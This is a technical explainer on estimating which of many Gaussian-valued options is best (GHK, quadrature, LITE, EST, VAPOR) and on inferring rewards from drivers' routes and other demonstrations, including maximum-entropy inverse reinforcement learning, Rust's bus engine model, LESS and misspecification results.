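In this example, every GHK draw gives a value between 0.50 and 0.76, whereas a counted draw gives either 0 or 1. One GHK draw is therefore about as precise as the average of fifty counted draws. The estimate can never be zero, and it changes smoothly with the parameters if the program reuses the same random numbers. Its logarithm is still slightly too low on average, but enough draws make that bias negligible.

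The GHK simulator handles correlated utilities and works well for menus of up to a few dozen options. The work per draw grows with k², and with hundreds of options each draw gives a product of hundreds of random factors, which varies so much that the average over draws becomes unreliable. Each run also gives the probability of only one option. This is enough for computing a likelihood, which uses only the probability of the option that the person picked.

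### A grid for independent utilities

When the utilities are independent, the probability is an integral over one variable, which a program can evaluate by numerical quadrature, without random draws. The program calculates the integrand at each point of a grid along the utility scale and adds up the results.

For the first option in the example, the integrand at a utility u is φ(u − 1)·Φ(u)², where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(u)² is the probability that both rivals have utilities below u. Adding up the integrand at the eight whole numbers from −2 to 5 gives 0.634, which is correct to three decimal places.

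Menet and colleagues use one grid of points for all k options. At each point u, the program multiplies the probabilities that each of the k utilities falls below u. Dividing this product by an option's own factor gives the probability that all its rivals fall below u, so the program does not need a separate product for each option. Menet and colleagues also prove how many points guarantee a given accuracy. In this example, an error of at most 0.001 is guaranteed with 1,350 points. This is far more than eight because the proof uses only the fact that the rivals' curve never falls, while the curve is also very smooth and so needs few points.

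Quadrature is therefore easy for any list of options short enough for a person to read, and it remains practical for thousands of options if their spreads are similar. It takes much more computation when the spreads differ greatly, because the grid has to be fine enough for the narrowest distribution and long enough for the widest. If the permitted error also shrinks as 1/k, the guaranteed version takes roughly k² operations.

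### One opponent instead of many

LITE (Linear-Time Independence-based Estimators) is meant for much larger sets, such as thousands of candidate molecules or settings for a drone's controller. These are problems in Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best option through a limited number of noisy trials. In this setting, the Gaussian distribution describes the searcher's uncertainty about each option's value, and the probability of being best indicates where to search next.

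LITE first ignores all correlations. Menet and colleagues argue that any method this fast has to do so. Suppose k options have equal means and variances, and all are independent except for one pair, whose correlation is nearly 1. Like the two buses, the pair splits one option's share of the probability, so each member has only half the probability of any other option. Computing this correctly requires identifying the pair among k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is too many to check in time that grows only in proportion to k.

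When utilities are positively correlated, as they usually are between neighbouring settings of a machine, a calculation that ignores the correlations overestimates how good the best option is. This happens because independent utilities have more chances to produce an exceptionally high value. Menet and colleagues observe that the calculation then spreads the probability too evenly, giving too little to the most promising options.

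The other approximation replaces all of an option's rivals with one. An option wins if it beats the best of the others, and LITE treats the utility of that best rival as Gaussian, with mean m and standard deviation s. Thurstone's law then gives the answer:

P(i) ≈ Φ( (μᵢ − m) / √(σᵢ² + s²) ).

The accurate version, A-LITE, sets m and s so that the Gaussian has the same quartiles as the value of the best rival. Quartiles here are the values below which a quantity falls 25 and 75 per cent of the time. In the three-option example, the value of the first option's best rival is the higher of two standard normal variables, which has quartiles of 0 and 1.108. The matching Gaussian has a mean of 0.554 and a standard deviation of 0.821. The formula then gives the first option a probability of 0.635, and the exact value is 0.634.

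Finding separate quartiles for every option's best rival would again take k² operations. The actual algorithm therefore matches quartiles once, for the best of all k options, and then approximately removes each option's own contribution. It takes the larger of two such estimates for each option and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the example it gives 0.631, 0.184 and 0.184.

With two options, the best rival is a single Gaussian variable, so matching its quartiles exactly would reproduce Thurstone's law. The shortcut introduces a small error, so for means of 1 and 0 the algorithm gives 0.758 instead of 0.760.

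### A bar that one option is expected to clear

The fast version, F-LITE, goes further and sets s to zero. It replaces the best rival with a fixed bar κ, the same for every option, and gives each option the probability of clearing it:

qᵢ = Φ( (μᵢ − κ) / σᵢ ), with κ chosen so that the qᵢ add up to one.

F-LITE sets the bar so that the expected number of options that clear it, which is the sum of the qᵢ, is one. By extreme value theory, the highest of many independent Gaussian utilities varies much less than a single utility does, so a fixed number is a fair substitute for it when there are many rivals. The approximation is poor when there are only one or two.

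The sum falls steadily as κ rises, so the algorithm can find κ by bisection:

1. Find the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/k. For three options it is 0.431.
2. Start with a lower limit of the smallest mean plus 0.431 times the smallest standard deviation, and an upper limit of the largest mean plus 0.431 times the largest standard deviation. For the example these are 0.431 and 1.431.
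3. Try the midpoint, 0.931. The qᵢ add up to 0.880, so the bar is too high, and the midpoint becomes the new upper limit.
4. Try the new midpoint, 0.681. The sum is 1.121, so the bar is too low, and this point becomes the new lower limit.
5. Continue until the probabilities at the two limits agree closely enough.

The search ends at κ = 0.803, with probabilities of 0.578, 0.211 and 0.211. Each step takes one pass through the options, and twenty steps narrow the interval by a factor of a million. The width of the starting interval grows only as √(log k), so the total computation is almost proportional to k.

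A training algorithm also needs to know how each probability responds to the parameters. Raising an option's mean raises its own chance of clearing the bar, but the bar then has to rise as well to keep the sum at one. Write hᵢ for φ((μᵢ − κ)/σᵢ)/σᵢ, the density of option i's utility at the bar, and H for the sum of all the hᵢ. The derivatives are

∂qᵢ/∂μᵢ = hᵢ · (1 − hᵢ/H) and ∂qᵢ/∂μⱼ = −hᵢhⱼ/H for j ≠ i.

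In the example, increasing the first option's mean by 0.1 raises its probability by about 0.023 and lowers each of the others by about 0.012. The derivative with respect to a standard deviation σⱼ is the derivative with respect to the mean μⱼ multiplied by (κ − μⱼ)/σⱼ. This factor is positive when option j's mean lies below the bar κ, which means its probability is less than one half. A larger standard deviation therefore raises the option's probability if it is below one half and lowers it if it is above.

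### Optimism and entropy

Menet and colleagues also show that F-LITE solves an optimisation problem. Among all ways of dividing a probability of one among the options, it maximises

Σᵢ pᵢ · (μᵢ + b(pᵢ)·σᵢ), where b(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/p.

Each option is worth its mean plus a bonus for uncertainty, which is its standard deviation times a multiplier b(p). Search algorithms use similar "upper confidence bound" rules to favour options that might turn out well. The multiplier grows as the option's probability p shrinks, which keeps every option's probability above zero. It is 0.68 for the option with probability 0.578 and 1.37 for those with probability 0.211. The bonus resembles a reward for entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread.

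As pᵢ increases, the total changes at the rate μᵢ − σᵢΦ⁻¹(pᵢ), and at the maximum this rate is the same for every option. Calling the shared rate κ and solving for pᵢ gives the F-LITE formula. The softmax rule solves a similar problem, but its bonus is ordinary entropy, which doesn't depend on the options' individual spreads.

Menet and colleagues use this result to explain Thompson sampling, a search method that tries each option with the probability that it is the best. The method explores both because it favours uncertain options and because it never commits fully to one. The result is less informative about how people choose lunch, since it describes the formula and not a mental process.

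### EST and VAPOR

Two earlier estimators also compare each option with a threshold. EST, from a 2016 paper by Zi Wang, Bolei Zhou and Stefanie Jegelka, sets the threshold at the expected utility of the best option and calculates the probability that only option i exceeds it. This is a lower bound on the probability that option i is the best, because an option can also be the best when several options exceed the threshold or none does. Menet and colleagues rescale the results to add up to one, which makes EST a stronger baseline.

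VAPOR, by Jean Tarbouriech, Tor Lattimore and Brendan O'Donoghue, maximises almost the same expression as F-LITE, but with the multiplier √(2 ln(1/p)) in place of b(p). It is designed for a wider class of distributions than the Gaussian, so it is likely to lose some accuracy in the Gaussian case. Solving it originally required a slow numerical search. Menet and colleagues found a formula for the solution that again contains a single bar, so bisection now solves VAPOR about as fast as it solves F-LITE.

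The table applies all the methods to the means of 1, 0 and 0.

| Method | First option | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.634 | 0.183 |
| A-LITE | 0.631 | 0.184 |
| F-LITE | 0.578 | 0.211 |
| VAPOR | 0.556 | 0.222 |
| EST, rescaled | 0.745 | 0.128 |

VAPOR's larger multiplier pushes the probabilities too close together. EST spreads them too far apart because its threshold is high, at 1.33, and the weaker options seldom exceed it.

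### Results on large sets

Menet and colleagues measured accuracy by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities. This distance is 5.6 per cent for F-LITE in the three-option example. The next table gives the average distances, in per cent, for five kinds of problem. In the "random" column, the utilities are independent, with means drawn between 0 and 5 and standard deviations between 0.5 and 10. The other four columns come from Bayesian optimisation of functions with 300 to 625 possible settings, where the utilities are correlated. They include artificial functions of one and two variables, the standard drop-wave test function, and a simulated quadcopter (a four-rotor drone).

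| Method | Random | One variable | Two variables | Drop-wave | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EST | 11.5 | 45.6 | 15.1 | 5.2 | 14.3 |
| VAPOR | 9.9 | 37.0 | 15.7 | 5.7 | 17.2 |
| F-LITE | 4.7 | 13.7 | 10.9 | 4.9 | 11.1 |
| A-LITE | 3.8 | 14.1 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| Quadrature | 0.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 9.0 |

Quadrature solves the independent problem almost exactly, so its row shows how much error comes from ignoring correlations. Ignoring correlations accounts for essentially all of A-LITE's error on the quadcopter but only about half with one variable, where the rest comes from the Gaussian approximation to the best rival. Both versions of LITE are more accurate than EST and VAPOR in every column, although on drop-wave the differences are close to the margin of error.

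The same team tested estimates of entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about which option is best. Counting estimates entropy poorly, because n draws can never give a value above ln n, however high the true entropy is. The root mean squared relative error of F-LITE was 36 per cent with one variable, 12 per cent with two, 5 per cent on drop-wave and 3 per cent on the quadcopter. For VAPOR it was 169, 34, 8 and 4 per cent. Menet and colleagues describe LITE as competitive with quadrature, which is fair for the last two problems, but on the first two quadrature's errors were 18 and 5 per cent, at most half of F-LITE's.

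The entropy estimates then guided a search among 250 settings. The search took 15 seconds with F-LITE and about 8 minutes with counting, and it also went better with F-LITE. The comparison favours F-LITE, because the counting version used only four draws per estimate to keep its running time down. With four draws, the entropy estimate can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39, whereas the true entropy for 250 settings can be as high as 5.52.

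In a search with 10,000 options and 800 steps, LITE took 30 seconds to calculate the entropy after every step, compared with an estimated 21 days for quadrature on the same processor. Per step, that is 0.04 seconds compared with about 37 minutes. Much of the quadrature time presumably comes from the fine grid needed for the worst-case guarantee, and a grid adapted to the problem might be much faster. Nobody ran quadrature on this search, so the experiment provides no evidence of LITE's accuracy at that size.

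To draw up a shortlist that probably contains the best option, a searcher should take the options with the highest probabilities, so the estimates only need to put the options in the right order. In a test on the quadcopter, shortlists based on counting contained the best setting 83.7 per cent of the time, averaged over all lengths of list. F-LITE scored 82.9 per cent and VAPOR 81.4 per cent, with standard errors of more than three points. A ranking by mean alone scored 67.5 per cent. A likelihood needs more accurate estimates because it depends on the probabilities themselves.

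### Small menus

People who give feedback to a learning system usually see between two and ten options, where a fixed bar is a poor substitute for the best rival. With two options, F-LITE can be solved by hand. The two probabilities have to add up to one, so (μ₁ − κ)/σ₁ must equal −(μ₂ − κ)/σ₂, and this gives

q₁ = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁ + σ₂) ).

The divisor in Thurstone's law for independent utilities is √(σ₁² + σ₂²). F-LITE adds standard deviations where it should add variances, so it always overstates the noise. The table shows the probability of the best option when its mean is 1, the other means are 0 and all the standard deviations are 1.

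| Options on the menu | Exact | F-LITE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.760 | 0.691 |
| 3 | 0.634 | 0.578 |
| 10 | 0.341 | 0.329 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.087 |

Part of F-LITE's error on pairs is only a matter of scale. If all the standard deviations are equal, a learner that fits F-LITE to pairs can correct for the wrong divisor by multiplying every utility gap by √2, and it then predicts every pair correctly. When the third option is added, however, the same rescaled gaps give the first option a probability of 0.670, while the true Gaussian value is 0.634. A softmax rule fitted to the same pairs gives 0.613, which is closer, even though F-LITE is designed to approximate the Gaussian value. The √2 correction also fails for pairs with unequal standard deviations. If they are 3 and 1, for example, F-LITE's divisor is too large by a factor of 1.26 instead of 1.41.

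F-LITE does better in some cases with unequal spreads. For the erratic restaurant and its two dependable competitors, whose means are equal and whose standard deviations are 3, 1 and 1, F-LITE gives the erratic one a probability of 0.426, compared with the exact value of 0.428.

There is little reason to accept these errors for ordinary human feedback. Quadrature gives the correct probability for independent utilities with negligible computation, and since the integrand is smooth, a program can calculate its derivatives on the same grid. If the options are correlated, the GHK simulator can handle menus of this size. F-LITE is useful when someone chooses from thousands of options, such as a whole catalogue, and the calculation must be repeated many times.

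### A spread for every option

Menet and colleagues suggest using LITE for reward learning. A neural network would output an expected reward and a standard deviation for every option. F-LITE would convert these into choice probabilities, and its derivatives would be used to train the network on people's choices. The usual Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models assume the same noise for every option, whereas this model could learn that people disagree more about some options than others. They add that this could prove essential for representing epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge.

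Letting the spread vary is reasonable, since a model with equal spreads gives a wrong estimate for the erratic restaurant. But the paper contains no experiment on preferences. All its tests start from known means and variances, and none involves recovering them from choices.

The independence assumption would also matter more here than in a search. Menet and colleagues remark that independence may hold by design in large-scale learning from human feedback. A modeller can build independence into the model, but that does not make it true of the people who choose. F-LITE gives the car and the two buses a probability of one third each, whatever the correlation between the buses. If the buses are similar, a learner with adjustable spreads can still fit the choices by giving the car a larger spread, because this predicts the same choices as a correlation between the buses. The fitted model would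 then imply that commuters disagree about the car.

The claim about epistemic uncertainty is the weakest part of the proposal. If 60 per cent of 10,000 people choose the curry over the soup, the standard deviation of the difference under Thurstone's law is about four times the gap between the means. The learner already knows that percentage to within about one point. The large spread describes how much people's choices vary, and another 10,000 choices would not reduce it.

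With few data, the fitted standard deviation can be misleading. Suppose the data contain one choice of an option, and the model already gives that option a probability above one half. The F-LITE derivatives show that reducing the option's standard deviation makes the observed choice more probable. Maximum likelihood will therefore tend to give a small standard deviation to an option with almost no data.

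*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) makes the same distinction for systems that assign images to categories. When such a system is trained by maximum likelihood, its probabilities reflect the randomness in the data but not the uncertainty that comes from having limited data. The paper's method also passes each option's score through the normal curve, but then divides the results by their total instead of moving a bar. This is even simpler than F-LITE, but as a model of choice it brings back independence of irrelevant alternatives, for the same reason as the softmax rule.

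A learner can represent both kinds of uncertainty if it keeps them apart. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), a paper on matching users with language models, does this for pairs. The probability of preferring one option is Φ of the estimated gap divided by

√(2ω² + Σ₁₁ + Σ₂₂ − 2Σ₁₂),

where ω² is the variance of the noise in people's choices, Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ are the variances of the learner's beliefs about the two utilities, and Σ₁₂ is their covariance. Suppose the estimated gap is 1 and ω is 1. If each belief also has a variance of 1 and the covariance is zero, the predicted probability is 0.691. As data accumulate and the beliefs become exact, it rises to 0.760 and stays there, because the noise in the choices remains. The proposal for LITE has only one standard deviation per option to do both jobs.

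*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026), the closest follow-up to date, inverts the F-LITE formula. It considers an observer who watches an algorithm play slot machines and wants to know the algorithm's estimate of how good each machine is. If the algorithm picks machines with F-LITE's probabilities, the observer can convert each probability to its point on the normal curve and multiply by the standard deviation of the algorithm's estimate for that machine. Subtracting one machine's result from another's gives the gap between their estimated values. For example, the probabilities 0.578 and 0.211 correspond to 0.197 and −0.803, so with standard deviations of 1 the gap is 1. The observer doesn't need to know the bar, because it cancels in the subtraction.

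The inversion works best when the algorithm is about equally likely to choose either machine. If the true probability is 0.500 and the observer estimates 0.501, the recovered point on the curve shifts by 0.0025. If the true probability is 0.001 and the observer estimates 0.002, the point shifts by 0.21. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which both machines have a substantial probability. Inferring utilities from options that people rarely choose would run into the same problem.

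The experiments simulate algorithms that choose among four machines, and include no human choices. The standard deviations do express ignorance here, but the observer calculates them from the number of times the algorithm has tried each machine, given the algorithm's starting beliefs and the noise in the rewards, rather than learning them from the choices. Whether a network could learn a useful standard deviation for each option from people's choices is an open question.

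## Drivers' routes: reading a demonstration as a choice

A learner can treat the route a driver takes across a city as a choice from all possible routes to the same place, even though nobody has listed those routes and the driver has never considered most of them. Researchers call an observed trajectory of this kind a demonstration. The learner infers from the driving alone how much the driver cares about time, turns and types of road.

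If R(ξ) is the total reward of a trajectory ξ, the softmax rule gives

P(ξ) = e^(R(ξ)) / Σ e^(R(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ on the menu. By the same argument as for shorter menus, this is the probability of optimality when each trajectory's utility is R(ξ) plus its own independent standard Gumbel noise.

### Taxis in Pittsburgh

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied this formula to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The researchers collected GPS positions for twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and divided them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403. Their map had over 300,000 road segments.

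The reward of a route was a weighted sum of 22 quantities, such as miles of motorway, miles of single-lane road and the number of hard left turns. The same weights applied to all drivers and destinations.

Ziebart and colleagues looked for a probability distribution over routes whose average counts match the drivers'. Many distributions do, so they took the one with the highest entropy, which favours no route beyond what the matching requires. This gives the softmax rule without starting from Gumbel noise, and the weights that match the counts are the ones that maximise the likelihood. The slope of the log-likelihood for each weight is the drivers' average count minus the count the model predicts. If the taxis make four left turns per trip and the model predicts six, lowering the weight on left turns raises the likelihood.

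At the maximum of the likelihood, routes drawn from the model have the same average feature counts as the drivers' routes. If the drivers' true reward is a weighted sum of those counts, the model's routes also earn the same average reward as the drivers' routes, whatever the true weights are. The model can therefore imitate the drivers well even if its learned weights differ from theirs.

The table shows the percentage match between each method's predicted route and the driver's. "Maximum margin" chooses weights to make the drivers' routes clearly better than all others, and "softmax at each turn" applies the softmax rule separately at every junction.

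| Method | Distance shared | Trips with at least 90 per cent shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4 | 43.1 |
| Maximum margin | 75.3 | 46.6 |
| Softmax at each turn | 77.3 | 50.4 |
| Softmax at each turn, lowest-cost route | 77.7 | 50.8 |
| Softmax over whole routes | 78.8 | 53.0 |

The improvements were statistically significant, but the last was only about one percentage point of distance. The predicted probabilities differed more. The average log-probability of a driver's route was −6.85 for softmax over whole routes and −7.91 for softmax at each turn, which makes a typical route 2.9 times as probable. (The paper's text describes these as training routes, but the caption of its table describes them as withheld ones.)

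In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same team used the taxi data to predict a driver's next turn and to guess the destination from the first part of a trip. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan name two later methods, Guided Cost Learning and Adversarial IRL, that learn rewards more robust to changes in the environment but make similar assumptions about the person.

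### Adding up routes that nobody can list

A trip through twenty junctions with two ways on at each has more than a million possible routes, and forty junctions give more than a trillion. The sum in the softmax rule is still manageable, because the total reward is a sum over road segments and its exponential is therefore a product. Routes that share a segment share a factor, which a program can take out of the sum. This is dynamic programming:

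1. Let Z(s) be the sum of e^(reward) over all ways of getting from place s to the destination. At the destination itself, Z = 1.
2. Work backwards with Z(s) = Σ e^(r(s,a)) · Z(s′), where the sum runs over the actions a at s, r(s,a) is the reward for the action and s′ is the place it leads to.
3. The probability of taking action a at s is e^(r(s,a)) · Z(s′) / Z(s).
4. Work forwards from the origin with these probabilities to find how often the model expects a driver to use each segment. This gives the predicted counts for the slope.

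For twenty junctions in a row, the recursion adds forty terms instead of a million. When the probabilities from step 3 are multiplied along a route, the intermediate Z's cancel, which leaves e^(R(ξ))/Z(origin), the softmax rule over whole routes. Real maps contain loops, so the number of routes is infinite, and the sum is finite only if driving round a loop reduces the reward enough. Ziebart and colleagues considered only a class of reasonably good routes, which saved time and excluded most loops.

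The recursion assumes that every action has a known outcome. Suppose a driver can take a safe road with reward 0, or a shortcut over a level crossing with reward 2 if the gate is open and −2 if it is closed, each with probability 1/2. Both choices have an average reward of 0. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues approximate the probability of a trajectory by multiplying e^(R(ξ)) by the probability of the outcomes along it. The shortcut then has a weight of (e² + e⁻²)/2 = 3.76 against 1 for the safe road, so the formula predicts that 79 per cent of drivers will take it, as if they could partly choose whether the gate is open. If drivers split evenly, the learned reward function will imply that they dislike the shortcut.

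The approximation assumes that chance has little effect on behaviour, which is reasonable for a road map. The team extended the method to random outcomes in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (2009).

### Noise on each action

Economists already handled chance by putting the noise on each action instead of each trajectory. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it. He replaced engines after about five years and 200,000 miles on average, but some lasted less than half as long and others almost twice as long.

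Rust wanted to know how much Zurcher believed an old engine cost the company, including the passenger goodwill lost in a breakdown, which no accounts record. For example, replacing an engine cost about 25 per cent more in the company's newer buses than in an older group, yet Zurcher did it 57,600 miles earlier on average. Rust infers that the newer buses' running costs must rise faster with mileage. He calls his task the "inverse" of the usual one because it works back from decisions to the objective.

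Zurcher could not choose a whole trajectory, because next month's mileage was uncertain. In Rust's model each of the two actions therefore gets a fresh Gumbel shock every month, which Iskhakov calls a taste shock in his lecture on the model. Zurcher knows this month's shocks but can only average over future ones. If the shocks have a mean of zero, the value Q of an action and the value V of a situation are

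Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)] and V(s) = ln Σ e^(Q(s,a)),

where E is the average over outcomes and γ is the discount factor, the weight on next month's value relative to this month's. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q(s,a)). At the level crossing, both actions have a Q of 0, so this model predicts an even split.

To fit the model to 104 buses, Rust solved these equations for one set of costs, calculated the likelihood of Zurcher's decisions, adjusted the costs and solved the equations again. He called this the nested fixed point algorithm.

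When outcomes are certain and γ is 1, V(s) is the logarithm of Z(s), and adding noise to each action gives the same route probabilities as adding noise to each route, provided the driver takes account of later noise. The turn-by-turn softmax that Ziebart and colleagues tested leaves out later noise, because it scores each turn by the best route that follows. In their example, three routes are equally good and two of them share their first stretch. Softmax over whole routes gives each a probability of 1/3. The turn-by-turn rule scores the two turns at the start equally, so the separate route gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. A driver in Rust's model values the shared stretch at ln 2 more than the separate route, because it leaves a choice open, so each route again has a probability of 1/3.

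Ziebart and colleagues treat the split of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 as a defect, partly because the probabilities change on the return journey, where the roads branch differently. However, the split is sensible if the two routes given 1/4 each are nearly the same.

### A false bonus for the motorway

Suppose a driver is indifferent between the motorway and the back streets and takes each half the time. There are two back-street routes, which differ by a single corner, and the driver takes each a quarter of the time. The driver therefore takes the motorway twice as often as either back-street route, so a softmax learner that treats all three routes as separate options infers that the motorway's reward is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69.

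This reverses the problem of the two buses, in which the softmax rule made a wrong forecast from correct utilities, because here it infers a wrong reward from correct frequencies. In another town with only one route through the back streets, the learner will predict that the driver takes the motorway 67 per cent of the time instead of the correct 50. The error grows with the number of route variants. A grid of streets five blocks by five has 252 shortest routes from corner to corner, so a driver indifferent between the grid and the motorway would appear to value the motorway more, by ln 252, or about 5.5.

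Transport researchers had noticed the underlying problem decades earlier. *On Stochastic Models of Traffic Assignment* (Daganzo and Sheffi, 1977) compared models of how trips spread over a road network and proposed one without the logit model's weakness on heavily overlapping routes. In the proposed model, drivers take the route that seems quickest to them. The perceived times on different stretches of road are independent Gaussian variables, each with variance proportional to the stretch's length, so the covariance between two routes' perceived times is the total variance of the stretches they share.

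If all three routes are 10 kilometres long and the two back-street routes share 9 kilometres, the correlation between those two is 0.9. The arcsine formula from the bus example then gives the motorway a probability of 0.449. A Gaussian learner can fit the observed share of one half with a motorway bonus of only about 0.18 standard deviations. With that bonus, it predicts a motorway share of 55 per cent in the town with one back-street route.

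### Covariance from uncertain weights

The same kind of correlation arises whenever the reward is a weighted sum of features and the weights are Gaussian. Write R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists the features of a trajectory and w has mean m and covariance matrix Σ. The reward then differs from its mean by (w − m)·φ(ξ). Multiplying this deviation by the one for another trajectory and averaging over w gives

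Cov(R(ξ), R(ξ′)) = φ(ξ)ᵀ Σ φ(ξ′).

If the weights are independent and each has variance σ², the difference between two trajectories' rewards has variance σ² times the squared distance between their feature lists. Trajectories with similar features therefore tend to have similar rewards, and those with identical features always have equal rewards. The model of overlapping roads is the case in which every stretch of road is a feature with its own independent weight.

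With only a few features, this model can give zero probability to routes that drivers might take. Suppose the menu has a route with 10 miles of motorway, a route with 10 miles of streets and a route with 5 miles of each. The mixed route's reward is always the average of the other two, so it can never be strictly the best, and the likelihood is zero if a driver takes it. To avoid this, the modeller has to add some independent noise to each route's reward. The modeller also has to decide whether the weights vary between trips or only between drivers. If they vary only between drivers, all of one driver's trips depend on the same draw of w.

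The Gaussian model cannot use the recursion, which works only because the exponential turns a sum into a product. With millions of routes in a city, computing the exact integral is infeasible. A program can still predict choices by simulation, repeatedly drawing a time for every stretch of road and finding the quickest route, without listing all the routes. Learning is harder because it needs the probability of the route a driver took. That route may not be the quickest in any of several thousand draws, and the GHK simulator cannot handle millions of routes.

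A compromise is to keep the softmax rule and penalise routes for overlapping, as the C-logit model does for road networks. Russo and Vitetta (2010), in *An implicit C-Logit assignment models*, develop a method for this model that does not list the routes.

### LESS: dividing by similarity

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, make a similar correction for robots that learn from people. They divide the softmax weight of each trajectory by its total similarity to all the trajectories on the menu, including itself:

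P(ξ) ∝ e^(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′).

The similarity s of two trajectories falls along a bell curve as the distance between their features grows. If s is 1 for identical features, each back-street route has a total similarity of about 2 and the motorway has 1. With equal rewards, the motorway then has a probability of 1/2 and each back-street route 1/4, which removes the false bonus.

LESS keeps a simple formula, but its probabilities are not in general probabilities of being the best option. For example, if a driver can choose between the motorway and an equally good back street, LESS gives each a probability of 0.50. Suppose a second back street is added that has a similarity of 0.8 to the first but is so bad that nobody takes it, which is possible when a small difference in features has a large effect on reward. The good back street's weight then falls by a factor of 1.8, and the motorway's share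 rises to 0.64. Such a rise is impossible in any random utility model, and the Gaussian model leaves the motorway at 0.50.

To test LESS on people, Bobu and colleagues showed online participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle. Some saw one good route to the left of the obstacle and one to the right, and 47.5 per cent chose the left. Others saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right, and 41 per cent chose the left. The softmax rule predicts 23 per cent for the second group based on the first group's answers, while LESS predicts 47.5 per cent. Only the softmax prediction differed significantly from the data.

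This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The second group had only 37 people, and the test treats the first group's 47.5 per cent as exact, although it comes from only about 40 people. If we allow for chance in both groups, the softmax prediction is about 1.8 standard errors from the data, just short of the usual threshold for significance. A Gaussian model with a correlation of 0.8 between the routes on the right would predict about 40 per cent, although that correlation was chosen after the results were known.

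In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each rule, the learner did better when it assumed the rule that had generated the data, whether that was LESS or softmax. The simulations also show that a learner that assumes softmax learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives and too much from one with few.

The team then asked twelve people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. A program cannot list every possible arm motion, so the learner used random samples of 10 to 1,000 motions as the options. On the laptop task, inferences from a single demonstration were more consistent across samples with LESS than with softmax when the samples had up to 100 motions, and about equally consistent when they had more. When the learner pooled all twelve demonstrations, softmax was more consistent. These comparisons don't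 measure accuracy, because nobody knows the true reward.

### When the assumed rule is wrong

People are unlikely to follow any of these rules exactly. This may not matter for a system that only has to imitate a driver, but it matters if the system will use the inferred reward in a different town or to work out what the driver wants.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors each rule tolerates. They describe behaviour by a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner has unlimited data and finds a reward function that would produce the observed policy if the assumed rule were true. One test is whether the policies that are best for this reward function are also best for the true one. A stricter test is whether the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

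| Assumed rule | Best policies are right if | Full order is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax on the value of the best continuation | Every action occurs, and the best ones occur most often | Only the noise level is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy (Rust's recursion) | No simple condition is known | Only the noise level is wrong |
| Perfect optimality | The rule is exactly right | Never guaranteed |

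The first entry for softmax is encouraging because a person's choice probabilities can have almost any form, as long as the most frequent actions are exactly the best ones. But the learner's family of reward functions must be rich enough to reproduce the behaviour, and a weighted sum of 22 road features may not be. The driver with the two similar back streets also fails the condition on frequency, because all three routes are equally good but the driver takes one more often than the others.

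None of the rules recovers rewards reliably if the discount factor or the model of what actions lead to is wrong. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.5 can have a reward of 1 now or 4 after three steps. The later reward is worth 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5 now, so they usually take the reward of 1. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will solve 0.9³ · x = 0.5 for the later reward x and get about 0.69. It will infer that the later reward is smaller than the earlier one, although it is four times as large.

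The discount factor can be hard to establish from the data. Ferrall (2021) reports in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* that Rust concluded the data "clearly reject" a discount factor of 0 in favour of 0.9999, but the test had a p-value of 0.053, which is not clear evidence. Ferrall also found errors in the original analysis, although correcting the data barely changed the p-values.

These results concern exact agreement, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct results. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures error as a distance between reward functions, which is 0 when the two functions rank all policies in the same order and is at most 1. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

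For example, a driver might take the motorway 50.5 per cent of the time. If something the model leaves out lowers that share by one percentage point, the learner infers a preference for the back streets. The distance ignores the overall size of the rewards, so this reversal counts as the maximum error. The mistake is harmless if the driver hardly cares which road they take, but serious if they care a great deal and choose erratically. These two kinds of driver cannot be distinguished by their shares alone.

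A learner can also be mistaken about which options a person had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues in which this mistake was catastrophic in some cases. Any learner that replaces all possible trajectories with a sample or a class of good routes runs this risk.

### When inference survives

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, although they also start with a negative result. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is extremely close to the assumed rule but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. This person departs from the rule only in tiny intervals around the actions the learner recorded. They consider such a person unlikely to exist.

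The positive result assumes that the log-likelihood is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning it has a single peak and curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the person's behaviour and the model. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a smaller bound on the error.

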